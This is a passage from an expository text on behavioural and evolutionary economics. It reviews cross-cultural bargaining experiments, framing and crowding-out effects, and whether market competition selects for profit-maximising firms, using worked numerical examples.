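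Proposers' motives are harder to infer, because a generous offer may be selfish. Suppose responders always accept $4 out of $10 but accept $2 only half the time. Offering $4 earns the proposer $6, while offering $2 earns $8 half the time, or $4 on average, so someone who wants only money offers $4. Henrich and colleagues used the actual rejections to estimate the most profitable offer in each society where they could. The average offer was higher than the estimate in all of these societies, though in about half of them the gap was too small to be sure of.

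Ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the gap. It could account for the offers of the Shona in Zimbabwe only if they valued a 50% chance of winning $9 at about four cents. But pessimism might explain the gap. In six societies, the average offer was just above the highest offer that a very pessimistic proposer could have expected responders to refuse. These proposers might therefore have wanted only money but been wrong about which offers their neighbours would refuse.

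The dictator game removes this possibility, because the second player must take whatever the first one gives. The researchers ran it in three societies, where the average gift was 20% among the Hadza, 31% among the Orma of Kenya and 32% among the Tsimane. Few or no players gave nothing, although that is the most common choice among students. So money is not the only motive in these societies, though most players still kept the larger share.

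Some groups in these comparisons had only ten pairs, and procedures varied. For example, the researchers explained the game to the Aché by comparing it with the way they share the fat of hunted animals. But procedure cannot explain all of the variation, because Henrich used the same instructions with three groups and got average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from the Mapuche of Chile and 48% from students in Los Angeles. A more basic limit is that the players did not know who their partners were. As *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* points out, people in many communities rarely deal with anyone whose identity and family they don't know, so the games reveal little about how the same people would treat a cousin or a neighbour.

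### Whether markets make people more selfish

Henrich and colleagues found that average offers were higher in societies with more trade, larger settlements and more complex politics, and also in those where people depend on cooperating with non-relatives, as the whale hunters do. People in more commercial societies therefore played less like the money model, although Bagehot expected economic theory to fit more of the world as commerce spread. The first three traits, taken as one factor, and dependence on cooperation together accounted for 47% of the variation between societies. A person's own wealth, sex, age and schooling predicted almost nothing about their offer.

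The measures were crude, since the fieldworkers ranked the societies by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010) reported a second round, led by Henrich, that used better measures and covered 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new. The team measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and in a town in Missouri. Going from zero to 100% was associated with giving about 17 percentage points more in the dictator game, and market integration alone accounted for 52% of the variation in average gifts.

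Correlations like these cannot show that markets make people fairer, since fair-minded societies may find it easier to trade. Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, used a case from Ethiopian history to separate the two explanations. In the late nineteenth century, the future emperor Menelik conquered the Arsi Oromo and built military camps on sites that were easy to defend. Markets grew up around the camps and outlasted them, so the markets' locations had little to do with how trusting or commercial the nearby villagers already were.

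Rustagi compared people from the same clan who use the same market but live at different distances from it. In a game where two players could each contribute up to six birr to a common pot, he scored how closely each person's contribution followed the other's. A score of zero means no response to the other player, and a score of one means contributing more whenever the other does. Living about 1.1 hours farther from the market on foot lowered the score by 0.18.

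This is probably because these markets deal mainly in livestock, and a buyer can't easily tell a healthy animal from a sick one. Villagers far from a market sell to people they will meet again, while those nearby sell to strangers and so need some other reason to trust and be trusted. Distance had no such effect when the market sold goods whose quality is easy to check. If this is right, the effect of commerce on people's motives depends on what they trade, and a market in standard goods might not change those motives.

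This evidence undermines the idea that experience of markets makes people behave as the money model describes in everything they do. It does not directly refute Bagehot, who was writing about prices and wages. A trader who gives a third of a windfall to a stranger may still sell a cow for the best price available.

### One game with two names

Societies differ in many ways, so a cleaner test changes only one detail. Liberman, Samuels and Ross did this in *The Name of the Game* (2004) with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get $14 if both cooperate and $10 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $17 and leaves the other with $7. Defecting then pays $3 more whatever the other player does, yet both players get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

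In the first experiment, 48 American students each played seven rounds of a game with the same partner. The researchers called it the Community Game for half the students and the Wall Street Game for the rest, but kept the rules and payments identical. Cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher in the Community Game. The researchers had recruited students whom dormitory advisers considered especially likely or especially unlikely to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict who cooperated. A second experiment with Israeli pilots also found that the name mattered far more than people who knew the players had expected.

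A game's label might change what players want, or only what they expect of each other. In a seven-round game, it might affect even players who want only money, because cooperating early can earn them more by keeping the partner cooperating. A single-round game rules out this explanation, since defecting then pays more whatever the partner does. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) ran such a test with 448 participants and still found 18.5 points more cooperation under the community label. But the label had no effect when one player moved first and the other could see the move before choosing. The second player in that version has no need to guess, so the label seems to have worked by changing expectations. Many people apparently want to cooperate if their partner does, and they use the label to judge how likely that is.

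*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews other experiments, which have given mixed results. Several found no clear difference, particularly in larger groups or when they compared a label with no label. The article also reports a new test in which 188 participants in Zurich played a game in groups of four. Each player had 20 points and could put any number of them into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. When participants played the game once, the label made no significant difference to contributions. Over ten rounds with changing partners, players contributed an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game.

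The researchers had separately measured each player's concern for others by asking them to divide money with a stranger, and this concern was about the same under both names. Players with a strong concern for others kept contributing in the Community Game, giving 76% of their points in the first round and 67% in the last. Similar players in the Wall Street Game fell from 49% to 29%. More selfish players cut their contributions under every name. The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because each name had only two sessions and the players in a session influence one another. The result still fits the earlier pattern, in which the name affects how far people act on motives they already have.

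### When a fine replaces a duty

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children after the four o'clock deadline. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without giving a reason.

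Late pickups at the six centres with the fine rose from an average of 8 a week per centre before it to about 16 while it was in force and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The other four centres showed no trend. A larger fine would presumably have worked, as Gneezy and Rustichini accept. A babysitter in Israel then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was a cheap way to buy extra time.

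But extra time had been free before the fine. The best-known explanation is that the fine displaced a sense of duty. Suppose an extra half hour is worth 15 shekels to a parent, who would pay 20 shekels to avoid the guilt of keeping the teacher waiting. Without a fine, the parent comes on time. If motives add up like forces, as Mill supposed, a fine of 10 shekels raises the cost of lateness from 20 to 30, and the parent has even more reason to be punctual. But if paying the fine makes the parent feel that the debt is settled, the guilt disappears. Lateness then costs 10 shekels and is worth 15, so the parent comes late.

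Economists call this *crowding out*. In this example, any fine below 15 increases lateness and any fine above 15 prevents it.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation in which parents are selfish throughout. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and they may have feared something serious, such as having their child expelled. When the centre announced a small fine, they learned that it was lenient. On this account only their beliefs changed, as with the firms in Lucas's tax example.

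The last four weeks favour this second explanation. Parents who had learned that a centre was lenient would still know it after the fine ended, so they would keep coming late. If parents had instead stopped feeling guilty because they were paying, we might expect the guilt to return once they paid nothing. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a social rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why it did not. They concluded that their data could not refute either explanation, which makes the experiment weaker evidence for crowding out than its fame suggests.

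A second experiment of theirs is harder to explain by self-interest. They paid people 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. One group received nothing more, and three others received an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The group promised 0.10 did worse than all the others, including the group promised nothing extra. People who cared only about money and effort would not try harder for no reward than for a small one. The group promised nothing extra must have had some other reason to try, such as pride or a sense of owing the experimenter an honest effort, and the tiny payment seems to have weakened that motive in the group offered it.

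### Whether a fair person is fair in every game

If money alone does not predict people's choices, an economist can add a second motive and hope that it is stable. The leading proposal, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, adds a dislike of unequal outcomes. For two players:

utility = own money − *α* × (amount behind the other) − *β* × (amount ahead of the other)

Here *α* measures how much a person minds having less than the other player, and *β* how much they mind having more. Someone who cares only about money has zero for both.

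Blanco, Engelmann and Normann's *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011) tested whether these numbers carry over between games. The same people played an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and a public-goods game, in which players choose how much to give to a common fund. The researchers then measured *α* and *β* in two of the games and used them to predict choices in the others.

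For example, someone who is indifferent between accepting £5 out of £20 and leaving both players with nothing has an *α* of 0.5, because the £5 gained just offsets the annoyance of being £10 behind. Someone who is indifferent between taking all £20 and an equal split of £12 each has a *β* of 0.4. Suppose this second person plays the prisoner's dilemma described above, in pounds, and sees the other player cooperate. Defecting yields £17 and a lead of £10, which is worth 17 − 0.4 × 10 = 13 to them. Cooperating is worth 14, so the model predicts cooperation, as it does for anyone whose *β* is above 0.3.

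The model predicted the behaviour of the whole group fairly well but individual behaviour much less well. If 40 people out of 100 have a *β* above 0.3 and 40 people cooperate, the model gets the total right even if it predicted that most of the cooperators would defect. An economist who had tested a different group in each game would have concluded that the fairness motive was stable.

*Who cooperates in repeated games* similarly reports that the amount people gave away in a dictator game did not predict whether they cooperated in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is less surprising than the first result, because even a selfish player can gain by cooperating when the game continues. But it is another reason not to label someone fair or selfish after watching them in one game.

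The money model also fails for many of the same people, so these findings do not support it. They show that adding one more number to a person's objective is not enough to make that objective stable, at least when researchers measure the number in a single short game. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, since people who are unsure what to do in an unfamiliar game may choose differently if they play it again.

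### Larger stakes

In most of these experiments, the stakes were small enough that people could afford to be generous or spiteful. Someone who refuses $2 out of $10 to punish an insult loses only $2. Earlier studies had raised the stakes to as much as three months' income without changing the basic results, and in 2005 Henrich and colleagues thought this largely resolved the concern about small stakes. But proposers in those studies made few low offers, so there was little evidence about how people respond to an unfair share of a large sum.

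Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues sought that evidence in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). They ran the game in poor villages in northeast India with sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of work. To produce more low offers, they told proposers in the instructions that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount. Responders were less likely to refuse a given percentage when the total was larger, and they rejected almost no offers at the highest stakes.

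Under the definition of dominance, this can happen without any change in what people want. Suppose a villager will give up at most 100 rupees to punish an unfair proposer. An offer of 20% is worth 4 rupees at the lowest stakes and 4,000 at the highest, so the villager refuses the first and accepts the second. To someone who observed only one of these games, responders would seem to put fairness above money in the small game and to care only about money in the large one.

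Only about two dozen pairs played for the largest sum, and the unusual instructions may have made low offers seem more acceptable. The result also concerns the cost of punishing someone, so it does not show that people become less kind or dutiful as the stakes rise. It does mean that small-stakes games exaggerate how often people in large transactions will give up money out of resentment.

### Competition and moral behaviour

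Competition is another reason why money might matter more in markets than elsewhere. In 2013 Falk and Szech reported that people were more willing to let a laboratory mouse die for money when they bargained in a market than when they decided alone. But the traders had made the decision repeatedly, and Rustagi notes that Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir showed in 2020 that this repetition caused the difference. *Revealing good deeds* summarises other laboratory markets, in which buyers could pay more for a product that did not harm a third person. Such products won up to half of the sales.

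Competition and morality can each be defined in many ways, so the result of a single experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour may depend more on the design than on any real effect. To address this, Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on the question for *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023). They chose 45 of the proposals at random and ran them all online with a total of 18,123 participants. Each participant took part in one design, either with competition or without it.

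On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.09 standard deviations, so knowing whether a person had faced competition would hardly help predict how they behaved. The effect also varied across designs by more than chance would explain. The spread of the true effects was about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single design. With roughly 400 people per design, that implies a spread of about 0.16 standard deviations. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in perhaps three designs out of ten.

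So these experiments give little support to the idea that competition generally makes people pursue money. They were short, though, and nobody in them could go bankrupt. Competition may change an industry much more by removing the firms that behave well than by changing the people who run firms, and a one-hour experiment cannot detect that.

### Maximising the growth of wealth

All the tests so far set money against some other motive. The physicist Ole Peters and others keep wealth as the only objective, but argue that people try to maximise the rate at which it grows over time rather than its average across all possible outcomes of a gamble. Their theory predicts that attitudes to risk will change with the setting even though the objective stays the same.

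Suppose someone with $100 can bet repeatedly on a fair coin. In the *additive* version, heads adds $50 and tails takes away $40, whatever the player's current wealth. In the *multiplicative* version, heads adds 50% of current wealth and tails takes away 40%. In both versions, the first toss leaves the player with $150 or $60, an average of $105.

After that they diverge. In the additive version, one head and one tail leave $110, and a player who gets 50 heads in 100 tosses ends with $600 (if debt is allowed). In the multiplicative version, one head and one tail leave 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90, in either order. Wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per toss, and a player who gets 50 heads in 100 tosses ends with about 52 cents. Average wealth across all players still rises by 5% per toss, to more than $13,000 after 100 tosses, but a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

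Someone who maximises the growth rate therefore accepts the additive bet and refuses the multiplicative one, while someone who always maximises average wealth accepts both. In the standard alternative, *expected utility theory*, people value each outcome by its utility, which may rise more slowly as they get richer. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, and who judges each toss by itself, refuses both bets at $100 because the two bets have the same possible results.

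Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested the prediction in *Ergodicity-Breaking Reveals Time Optimal Decision Making in Humans* (2021). Eighteen people in Copenhagen gambled with real money on two days, one with additive changes to their wealth and one with multiplicative changes. They first watched how each of a set of abstract images changed their wealth, and then chose between pairs of gambles built from the images. The participants avoided risk more on the multiplicative day. Their choices were close to those that would maximise growth in each setting, and the growth model explained them better than expected utility with a fixed attitude to risk.

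This is an impressive match for a theory with so little room for adjustment, but the sample was tiny. Participants also faced different ranges of gains and losses on the two days, which could itself have changed how cautious they were. And the growth rate matters most to someone who will keep betting for a long time, while participants in an experiment bet for a limited time and have other money outside it.

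On theoretical grounds, Doctor, Wakker and Wang argued in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020) that Peters misdescribed expected utility theory, which does not assume that an average across outcomes equals an average over time. An expected-utility maximiser who plans ahead can also treat the two bets differently, because repeating them many times leads to different final amounts. The Copenhagen result therefore counts most strongly against the idea that people judge each gamble separately by one fixed rule.

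A later experiment by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2022) offers partial support. They asked people to choose between bets, giving some people little time and others plenty. Time pressure made no difference to additive bets, but hurried people were more likely to pick the multiplicative bet with the higher growth rate. This suggests that people may follow the growth rule intuitively. However, the experiment is not a replication of the Copenhagen study, since it used stated choices and compared hurried with unhurried people. Even if the rule holds up, it covers how people take risks with their own money and does not explain why a Tsimane farmer gives a third of that money to a stranger.

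### When a minority decides the outcome

The money model often predicts market prices well, even though many people care about things other than money. To explain this, Camerer and Fehr argued in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (2006) that the outcome for a group depends both on how many of its members are selfish and on how its rules make people respond to one another. Under some rules a selfish minority leads everyone else to act selfishly, and under others a fair-minded minority leads selfish people to cooperate.

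An ultimatum game with a second responder shows how a selfish minority can determine the outcome. With one responder, an offer of $2 out of $10 is risky, because a fair-minded person may refuse and leave the proposer with nothing. With two responders, the deal goes to whichever accepts. If one of them would take $2, the other cannot punish the proposer by refusing and would only hand the $2 to a rival, so a fair-minded responder who sees this may as well accept too. The proposer gets $8, as the money model predicts, even if one of the two responders, or nearly everyone in the population they came from, dislikes the division.

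Players in a public-goods game may end up cooperating or contributing nothing. Suppose four people each have $10 and can put it into a fund that grows by 60% and is then split equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 40 cents to the giver, so a selfish player ends up $6 better off by giving nothing than by giving all $10. Many of the others are willing to give as long as everybody does, but they can punish the selfish player only by cutting their own contributions. They do so round after round, and a group with three cooperative members can end up with an empty fund.

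Now suppose that players can pay to fine each other, and three of the four know that the fourth is angry enough at free riders to fine them $8 each. A selfish player who keeps the $10 now saves $6 but loses $8, so contributing leaves that player $2 better off. The three contribute, and the fourth never has to fine anyone. An observer who saw only the full fund might conclude that all four players were generous.

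The money model can therefore fit a large market and fail in a small group made up of the same people. A trader in a large market usually can't change the price by refusing an unfair deal, so has little reason to refuse. In a small group, one person's refusal can change what everyone else gets. If one of the two responders leaves, the other may refuse the next $2 offer from the proposer who has been keeping $8. Market prices that fit the model are weak evidence about what traders want, especially since even simulated traders who bid at random can come close to the competitive price.

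## The argument that competition selects for profit

Many economists defend the profit assumption in its as-if form. They argue that firms with low earnings run out of capital while firms with high earnings expand, so an industry ends up behaving as if its firms maximised profit.

The best-known version is Milton Friedman's, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman accepted that a firm's decisions might come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", in a passage that *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) quotes. He argued that a firm whose decisions happen to match those of an informed profit maximiser prospers and gets the resources to expand, while a firm whose decisions don't match loses resources and needs outside money to survive. Motives mattered little to Friedman because he judged theories by their predictions, a position that Hausman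 (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, calls narrowly instrumentalist.

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Firms in an industry follow different rules, and some of these rules lead to the most profitable choices.
2. Each firm keeps its rule from year to year.
3. Firms that earn more grow faster, and firms that lose money shrink or close.
4. The same rules stay the most profitable for long enough that the differences in growth add up.
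5. Therefore, firms that act as if they maximised profit end up with most of the industry's capital.

The argument also implicitly assumes that a firm earns the most by acting like a profit maximiser, which is false in some industries with few firms.

### Realised profit and maximum profit

Armen Alchian made a weaker claim, though economists often credit him with the same argument. He began *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) by doubting that a firm can work out what to do from "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain. For example, one plan might earn $10 million on average but could lose $5 million, while another reliably earns $8 million. A manager can prefer either plan, and no one can say which would have earned more until afterwards. Choosing the higher average, as economists usually recommend, ignores the difference in risk.

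Alchian therefore looked at results instead of intentions. He wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success". A firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

He illustrated the idea with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will still be driving, though none of them planned a route. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller changes course.

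The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose half the firms in an industry employ ten workers per machine and the other half employ five. Wages rise, and every owner truthfully reports in a survey that they have not changed their workforce. Costs rise more for the firms with ten workers per machine, so more of them close, and the industry's average number of workers per machine falls. Alchian concluded that such surveys cannot refute the economist's prediction.

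This supports predictions about the direction of change, but it does not show that the survivors are near maximum profit. Alchian doubted that firms would reach it by trial and error. He compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. And if conditions change between trials, a firm can't tell whether its new method or the new conditions caused the result. Firms also copy the habits of successful rivals, such as a customary markup, without knowing which habits caused the success.

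Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. Similarly, a firm's survival for a hundred years proves little unless we know how many firms started. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck persists over time and is occasionally extreme. In this model, very good performance comes to reflect luck more than skill, and selection works against the most skilled firms.

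Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that strong competition turns Alchian's claim into Friedman's, because eventually only firms at or near maximum profit can cover their costs. But selection can only favour rules that some firm already uses, so it cannot select a profit maximiser if no firm maximises profit, as Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and mainstream defenders of maximisation now claim Alchian's article as their own.

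### How fast selection works

Suppose two firms start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn. One earns 10% a year, and the other earns 8% because it spends the difference on another aim, such as keeping an old factory open. After 50 years, each dollar in the first firm has grown to about $117 and each dollar in the second to about $47, so the first has about 71% of their joint capital. The first firm needs about 250 years to reach 99%. If it had started with a tenth of the second firm's capital, it would have needed about 125 years to catch up.

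After ten years, the first firm has only 55%, so selection is little help to an economist predicting how an industry will respond to a new law within a decade. Selection works faster when the sacrifice is larger. If the second firm spends so much on its other aim that it loses 2% a year, its share falls to 24% in ten years, and lenders may close it before then. Selection through reinvested profit can therefore remove disastrous rules fairly quickly while leaving moderately costly ones in place for generations. Surveys of factories have found many badly run firms still in business.

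The process could go faster if investors move money to the better firm or the weaker firm copies it. It could also stall. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which stronger strategies often never displaced weaker ones that had gained an early foothold.

### Whether firms keep their rules

The economist Sidney Winter pointed out in 1964 that firms grow because of the actions they take, but the argument works only if growth favours firms with lasting rules for choosing those actions. Friedman had allowed that a firm's decisions might be random. Suppose each firm tosses a coin every January, charging a high price on heads and a low price on tails, and the high price is always more profitable. The firms that toss heads earn more and grow, but the next January they are no more likely than other firms to choose the high price. On average,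 half of the industry's capital is in firms charging the low price, however long this continues.

Selection works only if firms keep doing whatever made them successful. A firm that replaces its managers or enters a new market as it grows may lose the rule that made it grow. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, observes that Winter's critique is much less well known than the essay it criticises.

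Winter later built models in which rules do persist. In the version he developed with Richard Nelson, all firms have the same technology and prices are fixed. One rule is therefore always the most profitable, and firms that follow it and reinvest their earnings come to dominate. Nelson and Winter recognised that fixed prices oversimplify the problem, because the ranking of rules by profit may depend on market conditions. For example, a firm that always undercuts its rivals may do well while they charge high prices, but badly once most of them adopt the same rule.

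The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should base their theories on selection itself rather than on profit maximisation, which selection produces only in some circumstances.

### Patience and changing prices

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley followed Koopmans's advice and let prices change as firms grow. In their first model, each firm has a single owner, who cannot borrow or invest in other firms. Every year the owner spends part of the firm's receipts and reinvests the rest. Owners foresee prices correctly, nothing happens by chance, and doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output. Under these assumptions, a profit maximiser drives out any firm with a consistently lower return if the two owners are equally patient.

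If the owners differ in patience, the less profitable firm can grow faster. Suppose the owner of the firm earning 10% reinvests 95% of its receipts each year, while the more patient owner of the firm earning 8% reinvests 98%. The first firm's capital grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 a year and the second's by 1.08 × 0.98, or about 1.058. After 50 years the more profitable firm has about 35% of their joint capital, compared with 71% if both owners reinvested the same share.

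The argument also requires that the firms compete with each other. If two firms are each the only producer of a different good that people cannot do without, neither firm can disappear, however badly its owner runs it. As a firm's output shrank, the good's price would rise until even a wasteful producer made money.

Even if every firm maximises profit with the technology it has, selection may favour the wrong technologies. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms turn the same input into two goods:

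| Firm | Units of good x from one unit of input | Units of good y from one unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Splitting a unit of input 30:70 between A and B yields 0.335 of x and 0.73 of y, more of both than D makes. A 92:8 split yields more of both than C makes. An efficient economy would therefore use only A and B.

But suppose people want the two goods together, like left and right shoes. When there is slightly too much x, its price collapses, and A loses much of its capital. The next year there is too much y, and B takes the loss. C and D each make a more even mix, so their returns swing less. As in the multiplicative coin bet, large swings shrink A's and B's capital over time. When the goods are complementary enough, A and B end up with nothing, and C and D, the two inefficient firms, own the industry.

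Blume and Easley also simulated an industry with only C and D, then added a newcomer with A's technology. The newcomer lost everything, even when it started with a third of the capital. But if A and B merged, the combined firm would drive out the others because it could shift capital between the two goods. So which technology survives can depend on how technologies are grouped into firms.

### Which investors survive

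Friedman expected outside investors to reinforce selection by refusing to fund unprofitable firms. If all investors forecast correctly, firms that waste money never open. Blume and Easley note that competition selects nothing in this case, because the investors were right from the outset. If some investors are mistaken, a wasteful firm can last as long as its backers have money, so selection depends on whether mistaken investors go broke.

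Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that markets favor investors with accurate beliefs when investors are equally patient and markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade a contract on every possible event. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One investor believes this, while another thinks the chance of rain is 60%. Each day, both divide all their wealth between contracts on rain and contracts on dry weather, in proportion to their beliefs.

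The first investor's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.5/0.6 on a rainy day and by 0.5/0.4 on a dry day, so it rises by about 4% over one day of each. If the two start with equal wealth, the first investor, whose belief is correct, has about 89% of the total after 100 days, 50 of them rainy. Patience also matters, because the better forecaster falls behind if they spend 3% of their wealth each day while the other spends nothing.

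This theorem is mainly about beliefs rather than objectives. It shows that investors with false beliefs lose their wealth to equally patient investors with true ones. The survivors may still have different objectives, and in complete markets investors' attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy a contract on every event that might affect a firm. When contracts are missing, the result can fail. For example, if optimists bid up the price of an asset, well-informed investors may sensibly save less, and their share of wealth may shrink to nothing. Norman also notes that the theorem takes the true path of the economy as given, although traders' actions may change that path.

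In an extreme example from Blume and Easley's 2002 article, one investor always puts an eighth of their savings into a firm that produces 20% less than a rival from the same input. The other expects the prices that would prevail if everyone were rational. The second investor eventually owns everything only if they start with more than 99.9% of the wealth, because their forecasts are wrong as long as the first investor has any influence on prices. To get this result, Blume and Easley chose a particular way for the second investor to divide their money, and other ways would have let that investor win. The example shows that selection can fail badly, but not how often it does.

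### Why a firm that maximises payouts eventually fails

Blume and Easley's model of firms has no randomness. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, let earnings vary at random and reached nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. They define a firm's profit as the total it can expect to pay its owners, with later payments discounted at the interest rate. In their model, a firm that maximises this total is certain to fail eventually, while firms with other policies may survive forever.

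Money kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but the owners have to wait for it. Each extra dollar of reserves adds less protection than the one before, so beyond some limit the owners gain more by taking the dollar out. A firm that maximises payouts never holds more than this limit, so a long enough run of losses will exhaust its reserves. A firm that operates indefinitely will certainly have such a run.

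By contrast, a firm that pays out a steady amount below its average earnings can build up reserves without limit. Dutta and Radner give its chance of never failing in a simple case:

chance of surviving forever = 1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

Here *m* is average yearly earnings, *w* the yearly payout, *y* the starting capital and *s* the variance of yearly earnings. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and starts with $28 million. If it pays out $5 million a year, its chance of surviving forever is about 94%. The chance falls to 67% at $8 million a year and to zero at $10 million.

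A cautious firm can still attract investors if it is unusually productive, because they only require the market rate of return, and the firm can offer them that while holding extra money back. If new cautious firms and payout maximisers both keep entering, the proportion of payout maximisers among the survivors falls towards zero.

This refutes the claim that competition *must* leave only profit maximisers, but how much it matters in practice depends on how long firms take to fail. For the firm just described, with an interest rate of 10%, the most profitable limit on reserves is about $28 million, and a firm that starts with reserves at that limit lasts about 137 years on average. With an interest rate of 5%, the limit is about $36 million and the average life is about 620 years. Few industries keep the same technology and laws for that long. The theorem matters more where earnings are volatile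 and reserves are small.

The result depends on several other assumptions. Growth must bring diminishing returns, every available strategy must carry some risk, and a firm that runs out of money must find it costly to raise more. Investors must also be unable to set up unlimited copies of the most productive firm at once, or they would fund only firms that maximise payouts. Dutta and Radner leave out takeovers, but accept that the threat of one might stop managers from piling up cash.

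### When aiming at profit earns less

In the theorems so far, no firm gains by changing how its rivals behave. A firm in an industry with few competitors can gain this way, and then the firm that aims at profit may not earn the most. John Vickers (1985), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), and Steven Sklivas (1987) showed this with models in which owners choose how to reward their managers.

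Suppose two firms make the same product. The price equals a constant minus their total output, and the constant exceeds the cost of making a unit by 12. Each firm's profit is then:

profit = own output × (12 − own output − rival's output)

If the rival makes 4 units, a firm earns the most by making (12 − 4)/2 = 4 units. Two profit-seeking firms therefore make 4 each, and each earns 4 × 4 = 16.

Now one owner pays its manager a bonus of 3 for every unit sold, on top of a share in profit that makes the manager value each unit of profit at one. The manager acts as if the gap were 15 and makes (15 − rival's output)/2. The rival, which still wants only profit, sees that the manager will flood the market and cuts back. The two choices are consistent when the first firm makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. Each unit then earns 3, so the first firm's profit is 18 and the rival's is 9. (These figures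 leave out the managers' pay, since the owner can lower the manager's salary to offset the bonus.)

If two firms reinvest their profits at the same rate, the one whose manager wants sales as well as profit grows faster than the one whose manager wants only profit. The owner doesn't have to plan this, since a manager who likes running a large company would have the same effect.

The rival's owner can also offer a bonus. If each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's choice, both set it at 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, less than the 16 each would earn if neither owner paid a bonus. But if only one owner dropped the bonus, that owner would earn only 10.24. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, and competition keeps both firms from pure profit-seeking even though both would earn more if they both adopted it.

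The bonus works only if the rival can observe it and believes that it will last. If the rival doesn't know about a bonus of 3, it keeps making 4 units. The manager makes 5.5, and the firm earns 13.75 instead of 16. The owner also has a reason to cancel the bonus secretly after announcing it. If the rival has already cut its output to 3 in response, the owner could then have the manager make 4.5 units and earn 20.25. A rival that expects this will ignore the announcement.

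Price competition reverses the effect. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products that cost nothing to make, and each sells 12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) units. If both firms maximize profit, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one owner *charges* its manager 0.75 for every unit sold, the manager raises the price to 4.40, and the rival responds by raising its price to 4.10. The first firm now earns 32.12 instead of 32, so its owner gains by making the manager less eager to sell.

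The rival, however, earns 33.62. The owner who departs from profit-seeking is better off than before, but the profit-seeking rival grows faster, so selection between these two firms favours profit-seeking. If there are many separate markets of this kind, though, the firm with the fee grows faster than profit-seekers that face only each other.

In *What to Maximize if You Must* (2007), Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed that such cases are typical. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims away from its real payoff, some amount of distortion raises that payoff if other players can observe the distortion. If players with higher payoffs multiply, the population will therefore not settle on players who maximise their real payoffs.

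In the bonus example, a bonus of 0.1 moves a firm only slightly away from its best output. If the rival doesn't react, the firm loses just 0.0025, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. But if the rival sees the bonus and cuts its output, the firm gains about 0.13. Some distortion in the right direction almost always raises profit, because the rival's response adds more than a small distortion loses.

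Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel found that such distortions can survive even if others observe them imperfectly. The distortions give a firm no advantage if nobody can observe them, or if the firm is too small to affect the price or its rivals' choices. In those cases a sales bonus only makes the firm produce too much. The hidden premise is therefore most likely to hold in markets with many small firms, and least likely where a few large firms watch one another closely.

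### Correct predictions from random choices

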